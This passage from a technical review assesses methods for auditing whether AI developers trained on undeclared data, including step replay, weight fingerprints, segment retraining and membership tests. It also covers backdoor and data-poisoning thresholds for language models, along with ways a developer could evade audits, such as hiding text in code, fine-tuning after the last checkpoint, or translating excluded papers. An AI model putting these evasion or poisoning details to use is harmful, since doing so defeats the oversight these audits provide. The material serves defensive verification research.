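The developer cannot tell in advance which steps the program will replay, because the choice depends on the result of each step. The program keeps the full state of each step until it has made this choice, then discards it for the 99% of steps that it doesn't replay.

The verifier can check the chain of records on a single processor core by confirming that the weights at the end of each step match those at the start of the next. Undeclared training between two recorded steps would cause a mismatch. Undeclared training within a recorded step would not, but replaying that step would give a different result from the one recorded.

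To fingerprint the weights, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the product. For example, if a row has the four weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and the random matrix has one column, (0.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.5), the product is −0.14. If the first weight changes to 0.4, the product becomes −0.13. Changing any single weight changes the product, but changes to two or more weights can cancel out. With 20 columns, at least 21 weights in the same row would have to change for the product to stay the same. A verifier can later fingerprint a released checkpoint the same way and find the record it belongs to.

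The program hashes the optimizer state in several independent rounds. Two different states have at most a one-half chance of matching in any one round, so with 20 rounds the chance of a false match is below one in a million.

The program computes one hash that fixes the contents of the whole batch and a list of short hashes, one for every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. A verifier with copies of the 20,000 biology papers can hash them in the same way and look for matches in the records. If the verifier finds none, and the replayed steps reproduce from their recorded batches, it has direct evidence that the developer left the papers out, which the memorization tests on declared data cannot provide. However, the search finds only word-for-word copies.

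A developer could also hide text in the training code, since a program that contains a document doesn't need to read it from the batch. The system therefore registers the compiled code and also measures its size.

The researchers tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory when 1% of steps were replayed. The GPUs in this setup spend much of their time exchanging data, which hides part of the slowdown from copying. The 19% figure is close to the 20% slowdown that Shavit thought developers would resist. Nobody has measured the overhead on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

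### What a 1% replay rate catches

The system had higher detection rates than Choi and colleagues' statistical tests, especially for data addition. The comparison also covered data subtraction and substitution, but it appears to leave out segment retraining, which Choi and colleagues rely on to catch additions.

*Training Witnesses* claims near-certain detection at any amount of altered text that could meaningfully poison a model. Whether this holds depends on how many steps the text falls in. If the program replays each step with probability p, and the developer altered k steps, the chance of replaying at least one altered step is

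1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures don't depend on the length of the run. They also don't depend on how much undeclared text each altered step contained, as long as the replay exposes it.

In the experiments, the researchers spread the altered sequences uniformly over the run. This is the easiest pattern to detect, because most altered sequences fall in different steps. The measured detection rates matched the theoretical ones almost exactly, which supports the formula. But the experiments don't show that detection is near-certain when the same amount of altered text falls in a few steps.

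If each of the 20,000 biology papers fell in a different step, the chance of missing all of them would be practically zero. If they instead filled whole batches of 491,520 tokens, they would occupy about 407 steps, and the chance of detection would still be 98%. For a 95% chance of detecting a change to only ten steps, the verifier would have to require a replay rate of about 26%, which would add far more to the cost of training.

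The formula also assumes that a replayed step always reveals the alteration. The proof in *Training Witnesses* guarantees less than that, because some changes to the weights leave the fingerprint as it was. To cover these, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight at each replay. The guaranteed chance of catching an altered step is then

p · G / N

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number of weights that such a change could touch. For a change to one row of a model with 2.02 billion weights, with 20 random columns, this is 0.01 × 21 / 2.02 billion, or about one in ten billion.

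This worst case probably matters little for the biology papers. Ordinary training on undeclared text changes nearly all the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so the 1% figure applies. The researchers also tried to change a finished 100-million-weight model's predictions on chosen text without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every attempt they reported.

Restarts are a larger concern. A developer who kept repeating a false run until one passed would need 1 / 0.99ᵏ full runs on average, where k is the number of altered steps. That is about 1.01 runs for one altered step, 2.7 for 100 and 20 for 300. The researchers put the average at about 100 runs, which is right only for about 458 altered steps. The real protection is the rule that the verifier registers each attempt before it starts and rejects any that the developer abandons. Large training runs often crash and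 resume, so a verifier would need a way to tell honest restarts from abandoned attempts.

### Trusting a program on the developer's machine

All of this depends on the record-keeping program, which runs on a machine the developer controls. The researchers disguise the program's inner workings and assume that the developer cannot imitate it, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record.

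The researchers tested this assumption by giving Kimi K3, an AI model, a copy of the software and asking it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. Kimi K3 had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a full professional security audit. The test is weak evidence of what a developer could do with a team of engineers and months to work on the problem, so a verifier with much at stake would want another safeguard.

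One alternative is to collect the evidence outside the developer's computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tapping the network inside the data centre and committing to records of the traffic. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the records in a facility with no outside connection.

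The working paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. These are cryptographic proofs like those described earlier, but they also keep the weights and data secret. They are slow because each must cover every operation in a training step, so *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) claims that such proofs can work for the largest training runs, though *Training Witnesses* describes the proposal as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware.

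### Re-running only the last layers

An auditor who replays steps on its own hardware can do less work by updating only part of the model. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which the developer reports each step as it happens. The auditor loads the weights from before the step, runs the declared batch through the whole model, and updates only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions of the next token. It rejects the step if the distance between its version of that layer and the developer's exceeds a threshold set from repeated honest runs.

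The auditor can check a single step by recomputing only the last layer's update, because that update depends only on the weights before the step, which the auditor has. This also saves time, because the auditor can stop computing gradients after the last layer. The check was sometimes three times as fast as the training step.

Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme on backdoors, in which a trigger phrase makes a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They fine-tuned four Llama, Falcon and Qwen models, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, on batches of 16,384 tokens, and poisoned 10% to 75% of the examples in a batch. For three of the models, poisoning 10% of the batch clearly increased the distance.

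For the Llama model, the last layer alone showed a clear shift only at 50% poisoning. But at 10%, the backdoor made the model refuse 56% of harmless requests containing the trigger, compared with 0.2% without poisoning, so the last-layer check would have missed an effective backdoor. Recomputing a few more layers improved detection.

Detection weakened when the auditor checked up to four steps at once on the Llama model, because the frozen early layers no longer matched the developer's. The scheme still detected one to three undeclared steps that the developer had added to a reported one. Three such steps increased the distance to more than three times that of a single poisoned step.

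The study does not cover the biology papers' case, because one paper would make up about 2% of a large pretraining batch, much less than the smallest share it tested. Seddik and colleagues tested only small models during fine-tuning and assumed that the auditor and the developer used identical hardware.

### How to compare the results of a replay

If the hardware differs, the auditor has to allow some mismatch, and checking single steps doesn't make that allowance safe. Su and colleagues tested this with the dishonest trainer described in the previous section, which pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as each check permits. Limiting the distance between the weights after every step had stopped the trainer on the Qwen language model, but on an image classifier the trainer still flipped 60% of its 100 target predictions. With ten steps between checks, it flipped all of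 them.

They also tested a scheme in which six other servers repeat the training honestly and the verifier looks for a model that behaves differently from the rest. On the Qwen model, the trainer still flipped 64% of its targets, compared with 86% under the memorization test. Under their own gradient comparison, the trainer flipped none of its targets on Qwen, the image classifier or a text classifier.

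Accuracy tests on the finished model would not have helped. In a separate experiment, the trainer changed ten chosen predictions of the image classifier, and its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues also tested simpler departures from the declared training, which are closer to what a data audit is meant to detect. The trainer left out one of the ten parts of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision, or changed part of the input. The researchers altered 200 of 1,000 stretches of training at each of six lengths, from 1 to 4,000 steps. The gradient comparison caught every alteration and rejected no unaltered stretch.

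For the Qwen model, changing a single input token produced gradient differences in single-step checks that were typically about 700 times the allowed limit. This is encouraging for finding undeclared text, but the test used fine-tuning on short inputs. One token would have much less effect in a pretraining batch of half a million.

The auditors choose which stretches of training to check only after the trainer has committed to all its saved states. In the main example, a committee of five, most of whom must be honest, re-runs 5% of a million-step fine-tuning job. The job and its audit together take 1.14 times as much work as training alone if each stretch is 2,000 steps long, but 16.5 times as much if each is a single step. Checking single steps takes more work because committee members have to load and authenticate saved states for every stretch they check. Although the job updates only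 24.9 million weights, the trainer has to store 90.6 tebibytes of evidence for single steps, compared with 46.5 gibibytes for the longer stretches.

Randomly checking long segments can be much less likely to catch tampering than randomly checking the same share of single steps. Suppose the trainer altered 100 consecutive steps within one segment of 2,000. Auditing 5% of the segments has a 5% chance of catching this, while auditing 5% of single steps has a 99.4% chance. *Training Witnesses* keeps the higher chance with less overhead by replaying steps while their state is still in memory, but the verifier has to trust the program on the developer's machine.

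Su and colleagues compensate for the low odds of catching a cheater by requiring the trainer to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. In their example, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable falls from about $2,436 when auditors check 1% of the run to $493 when they check 5%. The calculation depends on how much the trainer would gain by cheating undetected, which a regulator could hardly estimate for a model with hidden knowledge of biological weapons.

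### A learned judge

A verifier could also look for signs of a false training claim without re-running the developer's training. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains its own reference model by the declared method and records statistics of the gradient at every step, such as its size and how consistently it points in one direction. The verifier then trains a neural network to recognize the normal pattern in these statistics and applies this network to the statistics the developer reports. As a second check, the verifier re-runs ten random stretches of 50 steps each from saved checkpoints.

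The researchers tested this on three kinds of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights, none of them a language model. Some of the false runs had tampered gradients, some had corrupted training data, and in others the developer had skipped part of the training and made up the record. The researchers scored the system with F1, which combines the share of false runs it caught with the share of its rejections that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. The system scored 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 on the three networks, and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

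The re-runs alone scored as well as the full system or slightly better. Neither the judge nor two standard anomaly detectors could tell invented records from honest ones much better than chance. The judge also relies on statistics that the developer reports, so a developer could pass by submitting the statistics of a different, honest run.

If the developer invented a share s of the run, the chance that all k re-runs miss it is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 10% and k = 10, this is 35%, and the measured chance of a miss for the three networks ranged from 31% to 49%. The verifier would need 29 re-runs for a 95% chance of detection. If the developer altered only one stretch, ten re-runs would catch it only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

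One invented record passed even though the verifier re-ran a partly false stretch of training. Re-running the image network's training on GPUs didn't give exactly the same results, so the verifier had to set a wide tolerance, and the mismatch fell within it.

If the verifier reveals its random choices one epoch at a time and has a fixed total of ten, the developer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the remaining training. The verifier can avoid this by choosing each stretch of training independently with a fixed probability, as *Training Witnesses* does for single steps.

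The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier has to train its own reference model. This makes the judge impractical for large language models, where the verifier cannot do even one full retraining. The re-runs alone took less than 1.5 seconds per submission on these small networks. They caught every run with corrupted training data, because the corruption affected all of the re-run stretches. The researchers expect the re-runs to catch training on undeclared documents too, but have not tested this.

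## How few hazardous documents matter and how few an audit can detect

Replaying 1% of training steps would almost certainly detect 20,000 undeclared biology papers, but it would probably miss undeclared documents if there were only a few dozen. Whether that is good enough depends on how much text it takes to change what a model can do.

### Planting a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught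 the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but didn't work with 100. The 250 documents totaled 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When poisoned documents filled a larger part of each batch, the model needed more of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on such documents to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

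All 250 documents taught one simple association between a trigger and gibberish, which a model can produce without knowing anything. Helping someone with hazardous biology would take many separate facts and an understanding of how they fit together. Souly and colleagues do not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. For an auditor worried about the biology papers, 250 is therefore at the extreme low end of estimates for how many documents matter.

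### Teaching a body of knowledge

The best evidence on how hazardous text affects a model's knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which compared models trained with and without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens in a main stage and 50 billion in a final one. The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. If the removed documents were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens.

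Much of that text was harmless, because the word list also catches ordinary biology. In another version, a classifier scored the flagged documents, and the researchers removed only those it rated more likely than not to be hazardous. These made up 0.94% of the documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage, or about 6 billion tokens on the same assumption.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous ability. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other uses 1,076 questions, hides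 the options, and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

| | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown, 868 questions | 43.0% | 34.0% to 36.8% |
| Options hidden, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% to 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% to 44.8% |

With the options hidden, filtering lowered the model's score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. The unfiltered model must have learned what the filtered one lacks from text somewhere in those 47 billion tokens, probably from the few billion that the classifier was confident about. Either amount is much larger than the 200 million tokens in the 20,000 biology papers.

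The attempt to restore the missing knowledge is closer to the case of the biology papers. The researchers trained the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers that overlap with the WMDP questions. They made two passes totaling 305 million tokens, so each pass was about 152 million tokens, or 6,200 per paper. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge throughout. By contrast, the studies that *Deep Ignorance* reviews found that models given safeguards after training usually recover the suppressed knowledge within several hundred steps.

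This suggests that 20,000 hidden papers, used once, might teach a model less than a verifier fears, but it is weak reassurance for a large model. The models in the experiment were small and deliberately trained for a short time, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original WMDP questions. The researchers also expect that stronger methods of restoring the knowledge exist. A frontier model that already knows a lot of biology could plausibly learn more from each paper.

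### How often a model has to meet a fact

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats learning as a curve in which a model's chance of recalling a fact rises with the number of times it sees the fact. There is no fixed number of times a model must see a fact before it knows it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training.

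A model can be slow to learn difficult material. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were newer than the OLMo 2 models' training data. They resumed training a 7-billion-weight version under conditions close to its original pretraining and added the documents at 100 successive steps. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents rose only from 34.3% to 37.2%. When they replaced the documents with explanations of the same material, such as textbook chapters and blog posts, accuracy reached 42.3%.

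The loss changed much more than the accuracy. After 100 rounds of the original documents, the log-probability the model gave the correct words in test sentences rose from −16.3 to −10.0, making those words several hundred times as likely. A verifier measuring loss could therefore find traces of training on a document well before the model can use what is in it.

Simple facts need much less text, especially if the wording varies. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which rewording invented biographies raised recall of the facts in them from 9.7% to 96.6%. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that five rewordings are enough. Its own experiment used 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each per invented entity in each language, to imitate the way facts appear on the web.

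Repeating a single sentence works less well. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, models that learned a fact from repeated statements often gave only approximately right answers. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking.

As a very rough estimate from these figures, a body of 10,000 separate facts would take 1 million tokens at five 20-token rewordings per fact, or 50 million at 250 documents of that length per fact. Real papers would take more, because each uses thousands of tokens to convey a few new facts and because the low figure comes from simple biographical facts. The estimate also leaves out whatever it takes to connect the facts.

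A verifier can't easily count how often a model has already been trained on a fact from the declared data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a search for exact copies gives only a minimum, because a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a match. If the declared data covers the same facts in other words, a hidden paper adds less to the model's knowledge, and the verifier has more trouble tracing that knowledge to its source.

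### Comparing harm with detection

In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, one GPT-2 segment holds about 491 million tokens. The smallest addition tested was 5%, or about 25 million tokens, and segment retraining caught it. If 250 documents have 1,000 tokens each, they make up 0.05% of the segment, which is a hundred times smaller than that addition. With the longer documents that Souly and colleagues used, they would still be nearly 60 times smaller.

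If a frontier-size run has ten trillion tokens and 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each segment between checkpoints contains 10 billion tokens. In that case, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.0025% of a segment. An addition of 5% would be 500 million tokens, or 500,000 such documents, 2,000 times as many.

| Text | Tokens | Share of a GPT-2 segment | Share of a frontier-size segment |
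|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 1,000 tokens | 250,000 | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| 250 documents that planted a trigger | 420,000 | 0.09% | 0.004% |
| Smallest addition caught in GPT-2 | 25 million | 5% | 0.25% |
| One pass over the 24,453 WMDP papers | 152 million | 31% | 1.5% |
| 20,000 papers of 10,000 tokens | 200 million | 41% | 2% |

Retraining the right segment of the small GPT-2 run would therefore probably detect the number of papers needed to teach a body of knowledge, but nobody has shown that it would detect the number of documents needed to plant a trigger. In the frontier-size run, both are below 5%.

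Retraining clearly caught the 5% addition, the smallest tested on GPT-2, so the real limit is probably lower. An addition of about 3% was also detectable in the smallest Pythia model. How much lower the limit is depends on how quickly the gap between the reported and retrained checkpoints shrinks as less text is added. Like the weight changes discussed earlier, the gap could shrink in proportion to the amount of added text or only with its square root. With 100 times less text, the gap would be 10 to 100 times smaller, and with 2,000 times less, it would be 45 to 2,000 times smaller. The verifier could detect it only if honest re-runs agreed with each other that much more closely.

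Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on four graphics cards, so repeating them with additions of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% would take little compute. This would show how small an addition can be before retraining fails to detect it. Until someone does this, a verifier shouldn't claim that retraining rules out small additions. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations because it misses small additions.

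### Concentrated and scattered documents

Where the documents appear in the run also affects what each test can find. The table compares two cases for the 20,000 biology papers in the frontier-size run. The verifier either retrains 100 randomly chosen segments out of 1,000 or replays 1% of the steps. Each batch has 491,520 tokens.

| Test | All papers in one segment | Papers spread evenly over the run |
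|---|---|---|
| Weight-change screen | That segment's weights move 1% to 2% farther than declared data would move them | No segment stands out |
| Segment retraining | 10% chance of picking the segment, where the papers add 2% | Any segment will do, but the papers add only 0.002% |
| Memorization scores of the papers, if the verifier has copies | A single jump that all 20,000 papers share | About 20 papers jump in each segment |
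| Step replay | At least a 98% chance | Practically certain |

With segment retraining, the verifier will probably miss a single altered segment and may not notice 0.002% of extra text, but step replay avoids both problems.

Having copies of the papers would help the verifier even more. In the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, Banaei and colleagues estimated that they could detect training on a collection with 87 matched pairs of documents, using only an earlier checkpoint as a reference. If that carried over to pretraining, a few hundred documents in one segment would be enough, however large the segment, but 20 papers per segment would be too few. A passage that appears only once in the training data also leaves little trace in the finished model, as Wei and colleagues found when they tried to tell inserted passages from omitted ones.

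For 250 documents, the chance of detection by step replay ranges from near zero to near certainty. If each document falls in a different step, replaying 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. With 500 documents, the chance is 99%. *Training Witnesses* uses the quantities from Souly and colleagues to judge how much altered text is enough to matter. Its claim of near-certain detection holds for 500 scattered documents but is slightly overstated for 250.

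All 250 documents would also fit into one batch, and replay would then have a 1% chance of catching them. But the model would take only one training step on them, and the finding about crowded batches suggests that it would learn less from each document. The placement that replay is worst at detecting may therefore also be the least harmful. The evidence is thin, because Souly and colleagues tested only one backdoor, in batches where 10% to 50% of the text was special.

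### Choosing checkpoint spacing and replay rates

A verifier can choose its maximum segment length based on the smallest addition it wants to catch. If it trusts retraining only when hidden tokens make up at least 5% of a segment, the level tested in GPT-2, the longest segment it can allow is the number of tokens in that addition divided by 0.05.

For 250 documents of 1,000 tokens, this gives 5 million tokens, or about ten steps. The GPT-2 run would need 1,800 checkpoints instead of 18, and the frontier-size run would need 2 million. If the frontier model has 100 billion weights and each checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, including the optimizer state, those 2 million checkpoints would take up 2.4 exabytes, which is more than any auditor could reasonably request.

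For 20,000 papers in one place, the longest allowed segment is 4 billion tokens, so the audit needs 2,500 checkpoints and about 3 petabytes, which is far more realistic. If experiments showed that retraining works at 1%, the longest allowed segment would grow to 20 billion tokens, and the assumed 1,000 checkpoints would be more than enough.

Closer checkpoints make a short stretch of hidden text a larger share of its segment, so the weight-change screen is more likely to show a spike that locates it. They don't improve the verifier's chance of picking the right segment at random. If the verifier can retrain 10% of the run, its chance of covering one short stretch is about 10% whether the run has 1,000 segments or 2,500. If the papers are instead spread evenly, closer checkpoints change almost nothing until the segments are shorter than about 1,000 steps, the distance between papers. Until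 then, hidden text makes up about 0.002% of every segment. In shorter segments, the share rises wherever there is a paper, but the other segments contain no hidden text.

Replay rates are easier to choose. If the verifier wants a chance P of catching undeclared text that falls in k different steps, it has to replay at least this fraction of all steps:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

| Steps that contain undeclared text | Rate for a 95% chance | Rate for a 99% chance |
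|---|---|---|
| 407 (20,000 papers filling whole batches) | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 250 (one document in each) | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 11% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |

Replaying 2% of steps would therefore be enough for both the biology papers and 250 documents in separate steps. Replaying a step takes about as much compute as training on it, so a rate of 11% would add at least 11% to the training compute, plus the work of keeping the record. For text confined to a handful of steps, no practical rate gives good odds of detection. These figures hold only if replaying a step reveals any undeclared text in it, even a single document that makes up 0.2% of the batch.

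For pretraining claims, replay therefore looks like the best test, but it cannot help with a model that already exists. For such a model, the verifier has only the checkpoints the developer happened to save.

### Training after the last checkpoint

These calculations concern pretraining. A developer could train the finished model a little more after saving the last checkpoint it reports. No segment covers that training, so retraining and memorization tests on the transcript cannot find it, no matter how closely spaced the checkpoints are.

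Such training can use very little data. The restoration attempt in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, equal to 0.003% of a ten-trillion-token run, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Backdoors need even less data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

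The simplest defence is to check that the weights the developer releases are identical to the last checkpoint in the transcript. A model trained further after that checkpoint would fail. If the developer rounded the weights to a smaller number format before release, the verifier can round the checkpoint the same way before comparing. *Training Witnesses* makes this comparison through its fingerprints, and also checks a hash of the full weights and a few sampled values.

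This check works only if the verifier can obtain the weights that people use. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, a matching checkpoint shows that the audited model exists, but the servers could be running another one. The verifier would need a way to inspect the servers.

Developers normally train a model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The transcript therefore has to cover those stages too, up to the released weights. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is short enough that a verifier could often re-run all of it instead of having to pick the right segment. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify, because Choi and colleagues' seed method needs the data to exist in advance.

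How much a short undeclared fine-tune could do depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. In the unfiltered model, this quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, and the suppressed knowledge came back without any hazardous documents. The filtered models' scores did not change. If hazardous papers went into pretraining, a verifier could find only harmless text in the later stages even though the model's hazardous knowledge is easy to recover.

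## Paraphrased, translated and synthetic versions of excluded text

A model could learn the content of the 20,000 biology papers without training on any of their sentences. The same findings can appear in textbooks, translations and restatements generated by language models. Such text often enters training data for ordinary reasons. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), for example, describes a trillion-token pretraining dataset built by translating text across 36 languages.

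If the developer declared the rewritten text, its account of the training is true, so it should pass every test of whether it trained on the declared data. But the claim "We left out these 20,000 papers" can be accurate even when the declared data contains the same knowledge as the papers. The verifier first has to settle whether the claim covers those particular texts or the knowledge in them. If it covers the knowledge, the verifier has to review what the declared data means, not just match its wording against the papers.

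If the developer did not declare the rewritten text, the verifier is looking for a data addition with only the original papers to work from. Tests that need the exact words then fail. Segment retraining and step replay still work because they compare weights instead of searching for exact text.

### Which tests depend on the wording

| Test | Rewrites in the declared data | Undeclared rewrites |
|---|---|---|
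| Search for copies of the papers, by hash or shared runs of words | Misses them | Misses them |
| Certified seed | Matches | Matches |
| Order test and subtraction bound | Normal | Normal, unless the rewrites replaced much declared text |
| Memorization scores and forgetting curves of the original papers | Weak signal at best | Weak signal at best |
| Weight-change screen | Normal | Spike if the addition is large and concentrated |
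| Segment retraining | Matches | Mismatch if the addition is large enough |
| Step replay | Matches | Mismatch in a replayed step that contains them |

Only the copy search and the scores of the original papers depend on the wording of the hidden text. The order test and the subtraction bound need the exact wording of the declared text, which the verifier has.

Rewrites can also be much shorter than the originals. Summaries of 1,000 tokens each would total 20 million tokens, a tenth of the length of the papers, and would leave a smaller mismatch in a retrained segment than the full papers would. Step replay is less sensitive to length.

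### Measuring loss on reworded text

Most experiments on this question concern membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a training text gets a higher membership score than an unseen one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Several studies trained a model on the original text and tested it on a paraphrase. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used GPT-4 to paraphrase training texts from ArXiv, Wikipedia and Hacker News. The paraphrases' membership scores overlapped with those of both the original texts and unseen texts. At strict thresholds, the tests were likely to class the paraphrases as unseen.

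Two other papers found little or no drop in performance on paraphrased text, but their results don't help the verifier much. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.5392 for exact text and 0.5397 for paraphrases. Both are close to chance, so there was hardly any signal for paraphrasing to remove. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found little or no decline on paraphrases of WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts. But the unseen texts in WikiMIA concern more recent events than the training texts, so a test can score well by detecting the topic, which paraphrasing preserves.

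With the biology papers, the verifier has the reverse problem, since the model trained on the rewrite and the verifier holds the original. In the Hubble experiments described earlier, models that trained on reworded test questions did no better than guessing on the original questions. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that the average AUC fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60 when they fine-tuned a small add-on to a model on paraphrases instead of the originals. More of the signal survived when they fine-tuned the whole model.

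A verifier can partly make up for a weaker signal with more documents. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.68 the verifier needs about 50 suspect papers and 50 similar unseen ones for a 95% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 0.58, it needs about 270 of each. It has 20,000 papers, which is plenty by these figures, but the figures probably don't carry over to pretraining. Fine-tuning takes several passes through a small dataset and leaves a much stronger trace than a single pass in pretraining.

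Translation hides the signal more thoroughly. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions. Accuracy on the English test rose with each increase in the share of translated questions. The largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the smallest was from 55.3% to 58.1%. Yet a standard membership test on the English questions had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

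Abbas and colleagues also asked each question in English, Arabic and French, with the answer options shuffled, and counted how often the model chose the same answer in all three languages. Random guessing would produce the same answer 1 time in 16. After training on half of the Arabic questions, the Llama model's rate rose from 17.6% to 52.6% and the Qwen model's from 9.0% to 79.9%. The Mistral model gained the most in accuracy but became only slightly more consistent. A model that learned the subject without training on the questions could also answer consistently, so high consistency can show a verifier where to look but can't prove what the model trained on.

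Yao, Zhuang and colleagues had earlier found that text-overlap checks miss translated test questions (*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, 2024). They proposed replacing the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier, because the new options are unrelated to the question. A model that memorized the test remembers all the options as correct answers, so its score hardly improves. The method needs a fixed set of exam questions, so a verifier couldn't apply it directly to research papers.

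### Whether the knowledge survives the rewriting

A paraphrase can teach a model at least as well as the original. Lee and colleagues found that repeating the original documents improved their models up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40. This held for models with 7 billion weights or more, while paraphrases slightly hurt a model with 1 billion. Batch size also mattered. Lee and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which paraphrasing impaired the learning of facts with batches of 2,048 sequences, and another in which it helped with batches of 96. With large batches, the originals did nearly as well as the paraphrases overall, so a verifier can't assume that rewriting makes hidden papers more effective in a frontier run.

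In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, training on varied prompts that recalled or paraphrased a fact also helped the model use it flexibly, even when the training included no worked examples of applying it.

Much less knowledge seems to pass between languages during pretraining. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* measured this with 2,048 invented facts. The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages. They then fitted the accuracy in language A with

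accuracy = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The ratio β_B / β_A gives the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the smaller model.

At those rates, Arabic translations of the 20,000 biology papers would be equivalent to 180 to 1,180 papers in English. This is a rough estimate because learning isn't linear and the invented facts were much simpler than a research paper. The barrier seems to come largely from the languages using different tokens. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, almost nothing it learned from one copy carried over to the other. More may carry over between languages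 such as English and Spanish, which share an alphabet and many word fragments, but the researchers did not test such pairs.

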